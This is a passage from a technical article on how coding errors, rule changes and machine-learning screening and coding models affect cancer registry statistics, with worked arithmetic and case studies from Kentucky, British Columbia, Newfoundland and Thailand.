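observed cases = true cases × recall + cases wrongly moved in from other codes

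Suppose a registry records 20,000 cases a year, of which 40 are a rare type. A system with 90% recall finds 36 of them, but it also gives the rare code to 0.2% of the other 19,960 cases, or about 40. The registry then counts about 76 cases instead of 40, and fewer than half of those patients have the rare type. Yet the system decided correctly whether to assign this code in about 99.8% of the 20,000 cases.

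The same two rates do quite different things to cancers of different sizes.

| True cases among 20,000 | Correctly found (90%) | Wrongly moved in (0.2% of the rest) | Counted | Error in the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36 | 40 | 76 | +90% |
| 400 | 360 | 39 | 399 | about 0 |
| 4,000 | 3,600 | 32 | 3,632 | −9% |

Coding errors inflate the counts of rare cancers and reduce those of common ones. The count in the middle row is correct only because the cases lost and gained happen to cancel out. Anyone who uses those 399 records to study survival will still include about 39 patients with some other cancer.

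For the count of 40 to be correct at 90% recall, the system could wrongly move in only four cases, or one in every 5,000. If all 40 extra cases came from a cancer type with 4,000 cases a year, that type's count would fall by 1%, which nobody would think to investigate.

Human coding errors can also distort the apparent incidence of less common cancers. In the Tayside audit, four of the six differences of moderate importance involved lymphomas. The region averaged about 10 cases of Hodgkin's disease a year, 20 of one other lymphoma group and 28 of another, and Lapham and Waugh noted that a few misclassified cases could affect the apparent incidence.

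### Errors that all go one way

Take two cell types with 1,000 cases each, and a coder that gets 3% of them wrong. If the errors fall at random between the two, about 30 cases cross in each direction and both counts stay near 1,000, typically within 8 or so. If instead the coder always reads a certain ambiguous phrase as the second type, all 60 errors go the same way and the counts become 940 and 1,060. The error rate is 3% in both situations. (Random errors only cancel like this between codes of similar size. Between a common code and a rare one they inflate the rare one, as in the table above.)

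Some of the registrars' errors cancel because many people with different habits make them, though not all do. In Scotland, the share of site codes that changed on review ranged from 15% to 35% between regional registries. A single model's errors are more likely to fall in the same direction, because it will tend to read the same phrase the same way in every hospital in the state.

A constant bias does fairly little harm to a trend. If a registry always counts 97% of the true cases of some cancer, every year's figure is 3% too low, but the percentage change from year to year is right. Switching from staff to software can change the bias within a single year. If true cases fall by 1% a year and in year 3 the registry adopts a system that counts 3% more cases than its staff did, the reported count rises by about 2% that year.

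| Year | True cases | Counted cases | Apparent change on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| 2 | 990 | 990 | −1% |
| 3 (new system) | 980 | 1,010 | +2% |
| 4 | 970 | 999 | −1% |
| 5 | 961 | 989 | −1% |

The cancer's true incidence fell by 4% over the five years, but the published figures show a fall of 1%. Where true incidence changes by 1% to 2% a year, a 3% step in the figures equals one and a half to three years of real change.

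Switching to new software can create a false trend even if the software is more accurate than the staff. If the staff had been missing 3% of cases and the software finds them, the later counts are more accurate, but the trend across the switch is false. The switch therefore requires as much care when the software is better than the staff as when it is worse.

The step is easier to see in a larger series. Chance alone moves a count of 1,000 by about 3%, so a small registry may not notice the step. It moves a count of 100,000 by only about 0.3%, so a 3% jump there would look like a real and urgent finding. Outdated delay factors can also inflate the adjusted count in the same year. The registry can separate these effects from a real change in disease only if it has some cases coded both ways, which is one purpose of a parallel run.

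### Cancer PathCHART and the edit checks

A change in the rules can shift a curve in the same way, even if the coders stay the same. The current North American example is Cancer PathCHART, which the National Cancer Institute runs with registry, pathology and clinical organisations to set standards for which cell types can occur at which body sites. Before the project began, those standards had gone more than 15 years without a major revision, according to SEER's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the project, although pathologists had changed how they classify many tumours in the meantime.

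Pathologists and registrars classify combinations of site, cell type and behaviour, organ by organ, as valid, unlikely or impossible. Valid combinations pass the edit check. If a combination is unlikely, the registrar consults the medical record, the coding manual or a physician, and can then confirm the code with a manual override. The registrar must replace an impossible combination.

Sometimes the treating doctor or pathologist insists that a pairing the standard lists as impossible is correct. The registrar then reports it to SEER, and the PathCHART team reviews the standard. If the team agrees with the doctor, the registrar holds the case until the next update of the edit software.

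According to SEER's *Primary Products*, the lists apply to cancers diagnosed from 1 January 2024, but organs the project has not yet reviewed keep their 2023 standards. The rules therefore change on different dates for different organs.

Such a change could alter the trends for liver and bile-duct cancers, which have neighbouring site codes: C22.0 for the liver and C22.1 for the bile ducts inside it. As an invented example, suppose a registry records 10,000 cancers a year at C22.0 and 1,500 at C22.1, and that 500 of those at C22.0 are cholangiocarcinomas, which arise from bile-duct cells. If a new list no longer allowed cholangiocarcinoma at C22.0, registrars would move those 500 cases to C22.1. Bile-duct cancer would appear to rise by a third in one year and liver cancer to fall by 5%, although the true incidence of each had not changed. The total for C22 would stay level, so an analyst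 who suspects a coding change should look at the combined curve first. Applying the new rule to the older records would make the separate curves consistent over time.

Such changes also affect software, because a model trained on records from before 2024 has learned some pairings that are invalid under the current lists. Its past accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it will code cancers of those organs.

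Edit checks are still worth running on every automatic code because they catch nonexistent codes and pairings that make no sense. They miss plausible mistakes, as with the colon cancer in the lung biopsy, and they can hide a mistake if the software retries until its answer passes. Suppose a bone biopsy contains hepatocellular carcinoma, the common cancer of liver cells, and the system codes it as "bone, hepatocellular carcinoma". The edit check should reject this. The right correction is to change the site to the liver, but changing the cell type to a bone tumour will also pass, and no one will look at the case again. Failed edits and unlikely pairings should therefore go to a registrar, with the system's first answer attached.

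### What certification measures

North American registries already work to numerical standards, and a registry might look to them for its accuracy requirement. NAACCR's *Summary of Data Quality Criteria and Standards* (2025) sets two certification levels, Gold and Silver, for 2023 diagnoses. CDC's *NPCR Standards* sets one standard for data 23 months after the diagnosis year ends and a looser one at 12 months.

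| Measure | NAACCR Gold | NAACCR Silver | CDC at 23 months | CDC at 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of expected cases found | 95% | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| Records that pass the edit checks | 100% | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| Cases known only from a death certificate | 3% or fewer | 5% or fewer | 3% or fewer | no limit |
| Unresolved duplicates | under 0.1% | under 0.2% | 0.1% or fewer | 0.2% or fewer |
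| Records missing age, sex or county | 2% or fewer | 3% or fewer | 2% or fewer | 3% or fewer |
| Records missing race | 3% or fewer | 5% or fewer | 3% or fewer | 5% or fewer |

None of these lines measures whether the code is right. The missing values are in demographic fields. Death-certificate cases show how well the registry finds patients while they are alive. Completeness depends on case finding and on whether staff or software recognise a reportable cancer. Duplicates are somewhat related to coding, because a registry that codes two reports on one tumour to different organs may count two cancers.

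The edit line comes closest to measuring coding accuracy, but its wording can mislead. NAACCR's *Certification Levels & Recognition Logos* says that the variables behind a Silver registry's statistics are "97% error-free", but the criteria measure the share of records that pass edits. CDC's example of an edit is a check that flags a patient recorded as 80 years old at diagnosis in 2000 but born in 1980. A registry that coded every lobular breast cancer as ductal would still meet every criterion in the table, because both cell types are valid in the breast and the total number of cases would stay the same.

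SEER also sets goals for its registries. Those listed in the Cancer Registry of Greater California's *CRGC CHATS* (2021) include no records that fail SEER's edits, less than 2.5% with an unknown cause of death, and a one-year reporting delay below 2.5%. None of these three shows whether a code is right. A registry could add a limit on vague codes, but software could meet it by guessing a primary site for patients whose doctors couldn't find one, instead of coding it as unknown.

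The standards also apply to all cancers together. CDC's *Interpreting Incidence Data* warns that completeness and quality may vary by cancer site even when a registry meets the criteria overall, and that rates can differ between areas partly because some registries code the site more specifically than others.

Registries check the codes themselves through audits. CDC's *NPCR Program Manual* requires state registries to audit a sample from each reporting hospital at least once every five years, by re-abstracting records or by looking for missed cases. They must also take part in an independent evaluation of their own data at least as often. But neither the certification criteria nor CDC's numerical standards include a minimum share of correct site or morphology codes, so a registry that wants a minimum has to set its own.

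### Setting a limit for each use

How much coding error is acceptable depends on how people will use the figures. Errors in site or cell type hardly affect the total of all cancers, since a lung cancer miscoded as a bowel cancer still counts as one cancer. The total does depend on whether a tumour is reportable, whether it is invasive or in situ, and whether two reports describe the same tumour. If the true total changes by about 1% a year, a 0.5% shift caused by the switch to automated coding would equal half a year's change, which seems a sensible maximum.

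Statistics for common cancers can tolerate a fair number of errors in individual records, as the human baseline shows, provided that about as many cases are miscoded into each category as out of it.

Counting a rare cancer accurately requires a much lower error rate than any test is likely to demonstrate. To keep wrongly added cases to 5% of a true count of 40, the system could make only two such errors a year, or one in 10,000 cases. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, a registry would need about 30,000 test reports with no such errors, which is more than the example registry's yearly caseload. Having a registrar confirm all 76 cases that received the rare code takes far less work. This removes the 40 false cases but does not find the four that the system missed, so someone also has to search the cases coded as the types most easily confused with the rare one.

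In a small area with five expected cases, one wrong code changes the figure by 20%. The address matters as much as the diagnosis. In Scotland, 3.3% of registrations had a postcode error large enough to affect figures for postcode sectors, which analysts there commonly use as small areas. Automatic coding adds a risk because one laboratory may serve the whole area. If the software misreads that laboratory's usual wording, the map will show a false local excess or deficit of some cancer. The state's average accuracy would hide such errors, so the registry needs to measure accuracy separately for each large laboratory.

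Cluster investigations leave the least room for coding error. Suppose residents ask about six cases of a cancer in a town where two would be expected. Chance would produce six or more cases about 1.7% of the time. If two of the six are miscoded, the true count is four, and chance would produce four or more about 14% of the time. Two wrong codes can therefore make a cluster that probably doesn't deserve a full investigation look like one that does.

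The limits below follow from this arithmetic and the human baseline. They are starting values, and a registry with stable, slowly changing rates may want tighter ones.

| Use | What has to be right | Suggested limit |
|---|---|---|
| All-cancer totals | Reportable or not, invasive or in situ, one tumour or two | Change of method shifts the total by less than 0.5% |
| Common sites (1,000 or more cases a year) | The organ | Change of method shifts each count by less than 1%; organ wrong in at most 5% of cases, with errors in both directions |
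| Rare cancers | The full morphology code, and the site | Wrongly added cases under 5% of the true count; a registrar confirms every case and searches similar codes for missed ones |
| Small areas | The organ and the patient's address | As for common sites, and met separately for each large laboratory |
| Cluster investigations | Every individual case | No unreviewed codes; a registrar rereads the source records and looks for missed cases nearby |

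## Deciding which reports describe a reportable cancer

A registry must decide whether a pathology report describes a reportable cancer before anyone codes it. If screening software wrongly rejects a report, later review of the codes can't recover it. SEER's *Screening for Reportability* (2025), a chapter of the manual for the software that SEER registries share, says that reports flagged by the screening model go on to coding, while rejected reports are used to update the patient's follow-up information and leave the workflow. A registry can have the software delete rejected reports and can choose to keep a random sample for checking.

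Whether a tumour is reportable doesn't depend only on whether it is malignant. Basal cell carcinoma of the skin and in situ carcinoma of the cervix aren't reportable, according to the 2025 SEER rules in a copy from the State of Oregon. Some benign brain tumours are reportable. Under the 2024 rules, which Oregon also reproduces, malignant cells in a urine sample are reportable unless a later biopsy of the urinary tract is negative, so the correct decision on a urine report can depend on a biopsy report that doesn't exist yet.

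British Columbia's registry receives about 855,000 pathology reports a year, according to *Classifying Tumor Reportability Status From Unstructured Electronic Pathology Reports Using Language Models*. The registry removes reports on out-of-province patients and screening-programme messages, and the CDC's rule-based eMaRC software processes the remaining 570,000. eMaRC misses under 1% of reportable tumours, but about 38,000 of the 127,000 reports it flags are false alarms. Registrars used to read all 127,000, but since January 2024 two language models have sorted the flagged reports instead. The registry requires the models to keep 98% of the reportable reports because its registrars are about that accurate. A 2% miss rate would lose about 1,800 of the roughly 89,000 reportable reports each year, in addition to any that eMaRC missed.

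### Kentucky's three settings

The Kentucky Cancer Registry aimed to miss far fewer reportable cancers. Hands, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification*, built a version of OncoID, a neural network that sorts reports into reportable and non-reportable, from 1,380,533 of the registry's own reports. They trained it on 70% of these and used the rest for tuning and testing during development. The labels came from routine work in which one registrar had quickly sorted each report into categories such as "needs review", "recurrence" or "no cancer", keeping anything that might matter.

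The final test used another 418,166 reports, 37% of them labelled reportable. Registrars had sorted about half of the reports. The other half was a random sample of reports that nobody had read, because the registry's existing filter, a version of OncoID trained in Seattle, had rejected them. Hands and colleagues included them so that the test would resemble the mix of reports the registry actually receives. Without them, about three quarters of the test reports would have been reportable.

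During training, a model receives a penalty for each wrong answer. Hands and colleagues compared equal penalties with weightings of 15 to 1 and 30 to 1, which made the model more likely to flag a doubtful report. The last two columns convert their rates to counts for a registry that receives 100,000 reports in the same mix, about 37,000 reportable and 63,000 not.

| Model | F1 | Reportable reports missed | Non-reportable reports flagged | Missed reports per 100,000 | Extra reviews per 100,000 |
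|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, equal penalties | 0.971 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 890 | 1,300 |
| Kentucky, 15 to 1 | 0.922 | 0.3% | 9.7% | 110 | 6,100 |
| Kentucky, 30 to 1 | 0.901 | 0.2% | 12.8% | 70 | 8,100 |
| Seattle model | 0.860 | 1.0% | 18.3% | 370 | 11,500 |

Equal penalties gave the best F1 because F1 weights missed reports and false flags equally. That setting makes the fewest errors, about 2,200 per 100,000 reports, compared with 6,200 at 15 to 1. But a false flag takes a registrar perhaps a minute to read, while a missed report may leave a case out of the registry. Kentucky therefore chose the 15 to 1 setting, which had the lowest miss rate that kept false flags under 10%. Its staff would read about 43,000 of every 100,000 reports.

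Moving from equal penalties to 15 to 1 recovers about 780 reports for 4,800 extra reviews, or six reviews per recovered report. Moving from 15 to 1 to 30 to 1 recovers about 40 more for 2,000 extra reviews, or around 50 each. At a minute per review, those 2,000 reviews would take only about 33 hours a year, so a registry with slightly more staff time could reasonably have chosen a higher ratio. No outside standard settles the choice. NAACCR's *New Informatics Goals & Objectives* (2026) still lists defining how registries should validate AI output as a goal for 2026 to 2029.

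The time it takes to review a false flag also depends on the software. *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs* (Gondara, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) gives an illustration from British Columbia in which the tool marks the sentences that made it flag a report, and reading time drops from a minute to 30 seconds. At 30 seconds each, Kentucky's 6,100 extra reviews would take about 50 hours a year.

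The 9.7% would change with the mix of reports. The Kentucky model flagged 29% of the non-reportable test reports that registrars had sorted, all of which had already passed some filter. It flagged 4.6% of those that the Seattle filter had rejected. A registry whose laboratories filter reports before sending them would probably see a rate closer to 29%.

### A second look at the labels

All of these rates depend on the labels being right. To check the labels, Hands and colleagues drew 300 reports labelled reportable and 300 labelled non-reportable. Two registrars who had not assigned the original labels read each report independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The registrars judged each report by its text alone, using SEER's 2024 rules.

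By design, half the sample was labelled reportable, but the review reduced that share to 40%. Of the 300 reports labelled reportable, 62 turned out not to be, while only one of the other 300 turned out to be reportable. The same correction would cut the reportable share of the whole test set from 37% to about 30%. Careful readers also disagreed. The first reviewer found 247 reportable reports and the second found 219.

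The model flagged 61 of the 62 mislabelled reports, so it had evidently learned the original registrar's habit of keeping doubtful reports. In a registry with 100,000 reports, that habit would add roughly 7,500 reviews that find no reportable cancer, on top of the 6,100 in the table.

The habit also makes the miss rate look worse than it is. The chosen model missed 478 reports in the test. Hands and colleagues reread 30 of them and found nothing reportable in 26, several of which stated that there was no malignancy. If that sample is typical, about 15 of the 110 missed reports per 100,000 are real misses, though with a sample of only 30 the figure could be from 4 to 35. In that case, most of the 40 reports that the 30 to 1 setting would catch are probably mislabelled too, which makes Kentucky's choice look better.

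However, half of the test's reports count as non-reportable only because the Seattle filter rejected them. If that filter missed a cancer and the Kentucky model misses it too, the test counts the model's answer as correct. The 600 reviewed reports included 243 that the filter had rejected, and none was reportable. But zero out of 243 is still compatible with a rate of 1.2% among rejected reports, or about 600 per 100,000 reports overall, so the review can't rule out many more misses than the headline figure. Ruling that out would require reviewing a larger sample of rejected reports.

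Most of the misses Hands and colleagues found were in rare cancers. Among reports that registrars had linked to a registered case, the model missed about 1 in 10,000 for breast cancer and 1 in 2,000 for lung cancer. It missed the largest share for sites with few training examples, such as the tongue, mouth and gum. The four real misses in the reread sample were a benign brain condition, a rare head and neck cancer, a condition of the renal pelvis and a malignant condition of the cervix. Unlike a miscoded cancer, a rejected one creates no surplus elsewhere for an analyst to notice, so if screening missed 5% of gum cancers, the count would look the same as if there were 5% fewer cases.

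### Missed reports and missed patients

Most cancer patients have several documents, and the registry needs only one of them to find the case. SEER registries combine about 3.6 records for each case, according to 2024 slides from the National Cancer Institute. Hospital abstracts, case-finding lists and death certificates reach the registry separately, so it can still find a case through them if a model rejects the pathology report.

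A model that misses one of a patient's reportable reports is likely to miss the others, because they often come from the same laboratory, use the same wording and describe the same unusual tumour. The chance of missing all three reports for a patient who has three is therefore higher than the 1 in 37 million that Kentucky's miss rate would give if misses were independent.

At 3.6 records per case, 37,000 reportable reports would come from at least 10,000 patients. In the worst case, each of the 110 missed reports would be the only record of a different patient, and the registry would lose about 1% of its cases. That is too many if the change of method must shift the total by less than 0.5%. If only 15 of the misses are real, the registry would lose at most 0.15%.

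The patients most likely to be missed are those with a single report and no hospital stay, such as someone whose skin doctor removes a small melanoma in the office. Early counts put more patients in that position, because many of the reports that would identify a missed patient don't exist yet when a registry counts at two months, though they may add the patient to the count by 22 months. In *Development and Application of Deep Learning Models for Case Finding*, Toh, Kongkamol and colleagues (2026) studied 675,933 pathology reports from a large hospital in southern Thailand and found that only 28% of cancer patients' reports fell within 30 days of the recorded diagnosis date.

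The Thai results also show that a model can classify single reports well but be worse at identifying patients with cancer. Toh and colleagues trained some models only on reports that registrars had picked out as confirming the diagnosis, and others on every report from a cancer patient, relevant or not. They measured how often a model scored a random cancer case above a random non-cancer one. Models trained on the selected reports did best on single reports, at 99.9%. But when patients were identified by their highest-scoring report, these models reached only 92.9%, against 97.9% for those trained on all reports. Patients referred from elsewhere often had only follow-up or metastasis reports at this hospital, which the models trained on selected reports had not learned to recognise.

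Toh and colleagues examined 100 disagreements between their best model and the registry. In 45, the patient's diagnostic report was at another hospital, so no software could have found it. In nine, the model missed a reportable case, always a benign tumour of the central nervous system or a myelodysplastic syndrome, one of a group of bone marrow disorders. In five, the model was right and the registrars had overlooked a cancer.

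### A model from another state

The Seattle model in the last row of the table had done very well on Seattle reports. According to the National Cancer Institute's slides, the model's developers trained it on 3,796,593 of them. A version trained on reports from 2015 to 2020 was 99.65% accurate on reports from 2021 and 2022, so time had hardly affected its accuracy. Hands and colleagues give a lower figure for Seattle, 98.6%.

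The model trained on out-of-state reports was about 88% accurate in Kentucky, calculated from its miss and false-flag rates. On the same test, the model trained on local reports was about 94% accurate, missing less than a third as many reportable reports and flagging about half as many non-reportable ones. This is distribution shift, meaning that the reports a model now receives differ from those it learned from. Hands and colleagues suspect that diagnostic wording differs between the states, which seems likely, though privacy rules prevented them from comparing the two sets of reports directly. The local model's remaining errors, on about 6% of reports, probably come more from the labels and the difficulty of the test than from geography.

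The comparison isn't quite fair to either model. Many of the reports that registrars had sorted were in the test only because the Seattle model had flagged them, so they included a disproportionate number of its false alarms, and it flagged 82% of the non-reportable ones. In the other half, the labels were the Seattle model's own earlier rejections, which favoured it. After the test set was built, updates changed how the registry's software extracted text from the laboratories' messages, and in the final run the unchanged model flagged 1.8% of the reports it had once rejected. A registry can therefore change a model's inputs by updating other software, even if the model and the kinds of report it receives stay the same.

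Shift can also occur within one registry. *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting* (2024), by Gondara, Simkin and Devji, describes British Columbia's first reportability model, which classified 98% of reportable and 90% of non-reportable reports correctly in testing, but 85% and 70% in live use. The developers had deliberately collected many unusual kinds of non-reportable tumour for training and drew the test reports from the same collection, so testing could not show that these reports differed from those in live use. The model was also needlessly complicated, with score cut-offs that stopped working in live use. A simpler pair of models, trained on 40,000 randomly chosen reports, scored 98% and 92%, and a second audit found the same performance in live use.

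### Moving British Columbia's models to Newfoundland

Few registries have 1.38 million labelled reports, so a smaller one might prefer to adapt another registry's model. Simkin, Rizvi and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Natural Language Processing Models Across Jurisdictions*, tried this between British Columbia and the province of Newfoundland and Labrador.

They fine-tuned two models on Newfoundland reports that local registrars had labelled. GatorTron had been trained on a large body of clinical text, and BCCRTron was GatorTron trained further on about 1.1 million British Columbia pathology reports. No patient data crossed provincial borders when the model was shared. Fine-tuning used 31,694 reports for the first step, deciding whether a report describes cancer, and 7,821 for the second, deciding whether the cancer is reportable. It ran on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

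BCCRTron worked mainly from the checklist section that many pathologists fill in, and GatorTron from the free-text diagnosis. The system flagged a report if either model did. This rule can catch reports that one model misses, but it also combines the false alarms from both.

| | Missed at step one (cancer or not) | Missed at step two (reportable or not) |
|---|---|---|
| GatorTron alone | 48 | 54 |
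| BCCRTron alone | 54 | 46 |
| Either model flags | 24 | 33 |

The combined system missed about 0.5% of the roughly 4,400 cancers in the step-one test set and about 0.9% of the roughly 3,500 reportable cancers in the step-two test set, or around 1.5% over both steps. About 12% of the reports it flagged as cancer did not describe cancer, compared with 9% to 11% for the single models.

The pilot shows that a small registry can get a good screening model from modest hardware and a few tens of thousands of labelled reports. It doesn't show that pretraining on British Columbia reports helped. GatorTron, which had no such pretraining, did about as well as BCCRTron, although the comparison is blurred because the two models were pretrained on different text. Simkin and colleagues also did not test either model before local fine-tuning, so the pilot gives no estimate of how much performance a registry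 would lose by using another registry's model unchanged. Kentucky's experience with the Seattle model suggests that the loss could be large.

### Sorting reportable reports into tumour groups

After screening, British Columbia has about 90,000 reportable reports a year. Someone has to assign each report to one of 19 tumour groups, such as breast, lung or lymphoma, so that it can go to a registrar who specialises in that type of cancer. Sorting 100,000 reports takes roughly 900 hours, at about 30 seconds each, according to Gondara, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *ELM*. eMaRC assigned no group to 40% of the reports, and registrars had to check the rest.

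ELM (Ensemble of Language Models) does the sorting in four steps:

1. Three small language models read the first 512 tokens of the report (a token is a word or part of one), where the diagnosis usually is. Three more read the last 512, where pathologists often add comments.
2. Each of the six votes for a tumour group.
3. If at least five agree, the system accepts their answer, unless the group is cervix, multiple myeloma, skin or unknown primary, which registrars had identified as hard.
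4. All other reports go to a large language model, Mistral Nemo, on the registry's own computers. It receives the report, a shortlist of usually two to four groups, and rules such as "disease in the lymph nodes is lymphoma, disease in the bone marrow is leukaemia". It returns a group and a reason.

About 15% to 20% of reports reach the large model. ELM had an F1 of 0.94, averaged over the groups in proportion to their size, on 2,058 reports from 2023 and 2024 that registrars had labelled individually. The six small models without the large one scored 0.91, and the large model alone, choosing among all 19 groups, scored 0.88. eMaRC scored an estimated 0.64.

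Accuracy is a better reason than speed for not sending every report to the large model. Gondara and colleagues give speed as a reason, since the model needs two to three seconds per report, but 90,000 reports at three seconds each would take only 75 hours of computing a year. The accuracy argument may not hold for newer models. Mistral Nemo is a fairly small model from 2024, and its score of 0.88 is weak evidence of how well a current model would do alone.

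F1 was well below the average for some tumour groups. Sending the hard groups to the large model regardless of the vote raised F1 from 0.90 to 0.98 for cervix and from 0.58 to 0.74 for non-melanoma skin cancer, but only from 0.38 to 0.40 for unknown primary. The test had 19 skin reports and 16 with an unknown primary, so the scores for those two groups are rough. Of ELM's 123 errors, 31% involved metastases, including a liver biopsy "consistent with colorectal primary" that it put in the gastrointestinal group, which at this registry excludes the colon. Rare tumours accounted for another 23%, and reports describing more than one cancer for 19%.

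Sorting mistakes are easier to correct than screening mistakes, because a registrar who receives a colon cancer in the wrong queue can pass it on. Registry staff still check the reports that went to the large model, those in the hard groups and a random 5% of the rest, and quarterly audits have found no more errors than when people did all the sorting. Gondara and colleagues report both a 60% to 70% cut in manual review and a saving of 900 hours a year. These figures are inconsistent, because the whole task takes 900 hours and a cut of that size would save about 540 to 630.

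## Coding with classifiers trained on past registry records

Reports that pass screening still need to be coded, and software can learn to do this from the many records that registrars have already coded. One 2024 study pooled 2.77 million reports from six SEER registries, covering about 982,000 tumours, all coded by registrars. The software that SEER registries use today is a text classifier trained on similar archives.

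### Turning an archive into training data

A classifier learns from reports paired with their correct codes, but a registry's archive doesn't contain such pairs. Registrars code a tumour after reading everything about it, and the database stores the codes with the tumour or the patient, without noting which report determined them. SEER registries link each report to a tumour number. British Columbia's registry links reports only to a patient's health number, so if a patient has had two cancers, the database doesn't show which reports belong to each.

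The easiest way to get pairs is to copy a tumour's codes onto all of its reports, which researchers call label propagation. This is how the armpit lymph node report described earlier gets C50.4. Gao and colleagues trained a classifier this way on reports from Louisiana and Kentucky, then read 200 test reports for which it had picked the wrong site. In 80 of them, the text gave no sign of the registered site or mentioned several sites, usually because the report was an addendum or described a metastasis. The other 120 involved neighbouring organs, such as the cervix and the uterus, or a vague catch-all code. When the researchers, who were not registrars, coded these reports without seeing the registered site, they usually agreed with the classifier.

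To fix this, they also gave the classifier the tumour's other reports. That corrected 61 of the 80 errors and 35 of the 120, or 48% of the errors in the sample. But site accuracy on the whole test rose only from 90.1% to 93.0%, which is about 30% fewer errors, so the extra reports must also have turned nearly 2 in every 100 answers from right to wrong. Cell-type accuracy rose from 75.0% to 81.0%, or to 79.2% when the classifier could use only earlier reports, as it would have to in a registry that codes reports on arrival. The method also assumes that someone has already worked out which reports concern the same tumour.

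A registry could instead train only on tumours with a single report, where the label is more likely to fit the text. In the Louisiana and Kentucky archive, that would have thrown away 79% of the reports and left out most patients with a long series of biopsies and operations.

Ruocco, Simkin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Lost Provenance*, tried to work out which reports had informed the registrar, using a method called multiple-instance learning. It treats all of a patient's reports as one bag and gives a label only to the bag. They had 359,714 reports on 82,855 British Columbia patients, and the label was one of 12 tumour groups, such as lung or melanoma. A language model first turned each report into a list of 1,024 numbers. A small network then gave each report a relevance score *s* and converted the scores into weights that add up to 1:

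weight of report i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Suppose a lung cancer patient has a lung biopsy that scores 2, a lymph node report that scores 0 and a report on a harmless mole that scores −1. Their weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network predicts the tumour group from the weighted average of the three reports' lists of numbers. Training corrects only that one prediction, whereas label propagation would penalise the classifier for failing to find lung cancer in the mole report.

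Ruocco and colleagues then used the weights to clean the archive, keeping the quarter of reports with the highest weights, roughly one per patient. They labelled each of these reports with the patient's tumour group and trained an ordinary classifier on them. For testing, registrars had individually labelled 2,057 reports from 2025. The researchers used half to choose the cut-off and the other half to compare methods.

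| Training method | Macro-average F1 |
|---|---|
| Patient's label copied onto every report | 0.68 |
| Multiple-instance network used directly | 0.72 |
| All of a patient's reports joined into one text | 0.79 |
| Label copied only onto the highest-weighted quarter | 0.83 |

The gain from 0.68 to 0.83 took no extra work from registrars. But F1 for sarcoma, a group of cancers of bone and soft tissue, fell from 0.68 to 0.38. The classifier found 89% of the sarcomas, but only 25% of the reports it labeled as sarcoma were actually sarcoma. A registry that used these labels to count cancers would report about 3.6 times the true number of sarcomas.

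So far the method has only sorted reports into 12 groups, and nobody has shown that it works for hundreds of cell types. It assumes that at least one of the patient's pathology reports contains the answer, an assumption that fails when the registrar relied on a scan or the surgeon's notes. Ruocco and colleagues also left out patients with more than one tumour, whose reports are the hardest to match.

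Registries might also ask staff to highlight the words that justify a code. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?*, tested whether this is worth the effort. They started with 87,252 reports from New Jersey, Louisiana and Utah, and added 96,679 highlighted passages as extra training examples. Site accuracy rose from 88.5% to 88.8%. Adding the same number of ordinary labelled reports instead raised it to 90.3%, and the macro-average F1 from 0.57 to 0.61, so staff time seems better spent on labelling more reports.

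### Hand-written rules

Rule-based software doesn't need past records to train on. A programmer might write a rule that assigns site code C50.4 when the diagnosis contains "breast" and "upper outer quadrant". Anyone can read the rule, staff can correct it the same day, and they can add a new code just by writing another rule.

Each rule covers only the wordings its author thought of. Pathologists also write "UOQ" or "2 o'clock", or mention the upper outer quadrant only to say that an earlier biopsy there was benign. Every such case needs another rule, and the rules start to conflict. That may be why eMaRC left so many of British Columbia's reports unsorted. Rules are still useful for narrow tasks, such as spotting a newly introduced term.

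### From words to codes in HiSAN

Most of a pathology report is irrelevant to the code. The passages that registrars highlighted for Metzner and colleagues averaged 14 words, about 4% of the report. Santos, Tariq and colleagues (2022) write in *Automatic Classification of Cancer Pathology Reports* that the relevant part is usually two or three sentences with no fixed position, and that older kinds of neural network have difficulty retaining information over texts as long as these reports.

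The hierarchical self-attention network, or HiSAN, which researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory developed for SEER, deals with this by working up from words to lines to the whole document. By March 2024, 19 registries were using it, according to National Cancer Institute slides. It processes a report in these steps:

1. The software puts the text in lower case, replaces every decimal number and every whole number above 100 with a standard marker, and replaces any word that occurs fewer than five times in the archive with a marker for "unknown".
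2. It splits the report at its line breaks, and splits lines of more than 50 words again at punctuation marks.
3. It turns each word into a list of numbers, or vector, chosen so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors.
4. Within each line, the network compares every word with every other word, then combines them into one vector for the line, giving more weight to the words that matter for coding.
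5. It does the same with the lines, which gives one vector for the whole report.
6. Five separate output layers turn that vector into probabilities for site, subsite, cell type, behaviour and laterality.

The comparison in steps 4 and 5 is called self-attention:

output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are three versions of the word vectors, which the network computes with learned weights, and *d* is the length of each vector. Multiplying Q by K scores how relevant each word is to each other word. Softmax, the same formula as in the British Columbia example, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and these determine how much of each word's V goes into the result. The vector for "carcinoma" therefore differs between "invasive carcinoma" and "no carcinoma". Self-attention can also connect words that are far apart in a line. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, an earlier network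 that processed three to five neighbouring words at a time was almost as accurate as HiSAN on cell type, at 73.8% against 75.0%. But its macro-average F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 22.8 against HiSAN's 33.2, so most of HiSAN's advantage was on less common codes.

In step 6, each output layer scores every code on its list and applies softmax again to turn the scores into probabilities. If C50.4 scores 3.1, C50.9 scores 2.0, C50.2 scores 0.4 and all other codes are negligible, the probabilities are 71%, 24% and 5%. These probabilities cover only the listed codes, so the network always outputs one of them, even if the correct code isn't on the list. Because it predicts site and cell type separately, it may pair a prostate site with a lobular breast carcinoma, which an edit check has to catch.

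### Long-document transformers

With Path-BigBird (2024), Oak Ridge tried to improve on HiSAN by using a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Its vocabulary, training and handling of long texts differed from HiSAN's.

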